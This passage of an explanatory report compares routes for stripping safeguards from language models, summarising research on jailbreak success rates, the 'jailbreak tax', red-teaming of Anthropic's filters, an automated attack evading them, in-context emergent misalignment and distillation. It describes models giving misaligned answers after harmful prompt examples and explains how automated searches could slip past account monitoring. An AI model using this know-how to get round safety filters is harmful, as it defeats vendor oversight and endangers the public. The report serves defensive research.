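| **What the vendor can see** | Prompts and answers, including failed attempts | The training data, the tuned model, and its prompts and answers | Nothing |
| **Whether the vendor can repair it** | Yes, for all users at once | It can delete the variant and reject similar jobs | No |

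A user has to repeat a prompt jailbreak in every new conversation, but once someone posts a working prompt online, anyone with an account can use it. A customer who trains the refusals out of a private variant of a closed model can't pass that variant on. When someone removes the guardrails from a downloaded model, the change lasts across conversations and they can share the modified model.

After fine-tuning, most plainly worded harmful requests work, as Qi and colleagues and Tian and colleagues found. Prompt jailbreaks are less predictable. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried a range of attacks on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the success rates of the prompt jailbreaks ranged from under 20% to over 99%.

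A vendor that discovers a prompt jailbreak can change its filter or retrain the model, and every customer gets the fix. It can delete a fine-tuned variant just as quickly, but this fixes less because the original model is still as easy to fine-tune and the next customer may use different data. AISI warns that fine-tuning APIs may add weaknesses that are difficult to address. A vendor can't switch off a model that has been downloaded, and Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

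### What a jailbreak costs in ability

Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so it is hard to measure the quality of a jailbroken model's answers to dangerous questions. Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless questions whose answers they could check. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama models to decline mathematics or biology questions, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. They also reworded school mathematics problems to mention bombs or drugs, so that Claude's own guardrails would make it refuse.

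They call the lost accuracy the jailbreak tax:

tax = (B − J) / B

B is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse, and J is its accuracy after the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answered. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging attack had a tax of 91%, so the jailbroken model got only about 8% of the problems it answered right. Other prompt jailbreaks barely lowered its accuracy, and a high success rate didn't predict a low tax. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell by up to 26%.

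Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy in the same tests. The comparison slightly favors fine-tuning, because the researchers trained the Llama models on correct answers in the same subject they had made those models refuse. Halloran's fine-tuned models did lose some ability, so an attacker can't count on fine-tuning to preserve all of it.

A newer study found much smaller losses in strong models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 prompt jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using five multiple-choice science tests, mostly about biology. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7%.

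Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit from size among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. Most of Zhu and colleagues' 28 attacks disguise the text of the request, and they found that Opus 4.5 could read disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. The attacks that most degraded Llama's answers reworded the request instead, and a larger model may have less of an advantage there. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, so an attacker who tried fewer would probably get worse answers.

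The studies also differ on whether harder questions increase the tax. In the Llama tests, harder mathematics didn't lead to a higher tax. The Claude models lost an average of 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on memory. With only five tests, this pattern could have another cause, such as the length of the questions. But in a preliminary trial on a task where the model had to act over several steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals lost an average of 40% under a selection of the jailbreaks. A long criminal project is probably closer to that task than to a multiple-choice test, so 7.7% may underestimate the loss in practice.

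Even so, the loss is small compared with the difference between model generations. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored an ordinary Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and smaller Claude model, on all five tests. Someone who can jailbreak a current model by prompting may therefore get better answers than someone who trains the refusals out of a model as old as GPT-4.1. Ending the fine-tuning of old models does little to prevent the misuse of new ones, which depends more on how well the new models' refusals and filters resist jailbreaks.

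### How the filters have performed

A prompt jailbreak of a well-defended model has to overcome both the model's refusals and an external filter. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals beforehand, leaving only the filter. In the FAR.AI study, fine-tuning removed nearly all the safeguards despite moderation.

The most detailed public results concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions by inviting people to try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

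| Version of the filter | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Reads each answer together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheaper first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final version starts with a probe that reads the model's activations, much like the one Youstra and colleagues built for fine-tuned models. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system needs 3.5% of the computing power of the previous generation's filter and blocks about one ordinary request in 2,000. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

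These numbers are good, but the improvement is less certain than it looks because the vulnerabilities are so few. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If they occur independently, the chance of finding none or one is

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

So a filter no better than the old one would do this well about one time in eight. The attackers' rewards and questions also changed between some of the tests. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table.

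Four months later, Zhu and colleagues reported a much worse result. They ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, against the filters on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Between 92% and 100% of the harmful requests got past, and the attack reduced the models' ability by less than 5%. The versions of the attack that best evaded the filter didn't degrade the answers more than the others did. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks hardly ever got past the filter, and some of those that often got past it reduced the model's ability by about a third.

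The test used only 25 harmful requests, all in biology, so 92% means 23 of them. The result is still strong evidence that the filters have a serious weakness, especially since it comes from the company that sells the models. An outsider might not succeed as easily, because an automated search normally involves many failed attempts, and a vendor that watches for accounts with a lot of blocked requests might close the account before the search finishes. The evasion rate measures the filter without that protection.

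Anthropic's results also don't apply to every kind of misuse. A filter for weapons questions isn't designed to catch a request for help with fraud. AISI often found models much easier to jailbreak on topics outside biology, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak.

### Emergent misalignment from prompts alone

Prompts can also bring out something like emergent misalignment. A model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any training (in-context learning). Schreiber and Goldstein report that in 2025 Afonin and colleagues got misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time by putting examples of bad medical and security advice in prompts. Examples of insecure code had no such effect, although training on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o.

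The effect varies greatly between newer models. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues put examples of reckless financial or sports advice in the prompt, then asked questions from a standard set of 64. When the examples were presented in one way, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. When the same advice was presented in another way, the rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher. The gap was 10.9 points for financial advice in xAI's Grok 4.1. They found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

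Gemini's bad answers extended beyond the subject of the reckless advice. After the team removed every question close to money, physical risk, medicine or crime, about 30% of the answers to the remaining 35 questions were still misaligned. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced which answer confirmed that the answers differed between prompts.

This effect is weaker than one produced by fine-tuning because it lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. The same model behaves normally in the next conversation, and other users are unaffected. A fine-tuned variant stays misaligned for everyone who uses it, and nothing in the prompt warns them. The effect's rate is no lower than the 7.5% that fine-tuning reached in GPT-4o, though the two were measured on different questions and with different judges.

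A company that builds a product on the model can also counter the effect with a system message. Liu and colleagues tested two attacks with two kinds of advice, and between 40.0% and 56.2% of Gemini's answers were misaligned. After they added a system message telling the model how to treat the examples, none of the 105 answers in any of the four tests was misaligned. They didn't try attacks designed to overcome the message. This defence also wouldn't stop a customer who writes the system message and wants the bad behaviour, but the more realistic danger is a product that accidentally includes bad material in its own prompts.

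### Evidence from open-weight models

Most research on guardrails uses open-weight models, and a weakness in one of them may not exist in a closed model. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026) found some weaknesses by studying only open-weight models, then showed that these carried over to GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. We should expect some overlap because developers train different models to refuse in similar ways.

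Other results don't transfer between open and closed models. The open-weight Qwen and Mistral models that Liu and colleagues tested mostly refused or wrote incoherently when given the prompts that misaligned Gemini. Most open-weight models also resisted the insecure-code training that misaligned GPT-4o. A closed model's developer can learn what to look for from a test on Llama, but still has to run the test on its own model.

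### Copied abilities and stolen weights

Someone can also train another model, the student, on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. The closed model supplies the answers aᵢ in the fine-tuning formula, and the training changes the student's weights. The student can acquire some of the closed model's abilities without its guardrails. For instance, if the collected answers are all helpful replies to ordinary questions, nothing in the training penalty rewards refusing. The student may also learn to refuse if the answers include refusals.

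Distillation trains a separate student model and leaves the closed model refusing as before. The student isn't a full copy, since it learns only from the answers it gets and may be too small to match the original. But the student's owner holds its weights, so the closed model's vendor can't filter the student's answers or withdraw it. Distillation can also pass on unwanted traits. Schreiber and Goldstein cite 2025 research by Cloud and colleagues in which misalignment passed from one model to another this way.

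Stealing the weights would have a more drastic effect, because the thief would get all of the model's abilities at once. In the comparison of the three routes, a stolen copy would belong with the downloaded models. The expensive hardware needed to run a very large model would keep many individuals from using a stolen copy, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

Even if no weights are stolen, AISI expects the protection of closed models to be temporary, because the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly. Good safeguards on the strongest models lengthen the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and that ability becoming cheap and widely available. That time is already short because open-weight models are only months behind, and a theft could end it immediately.
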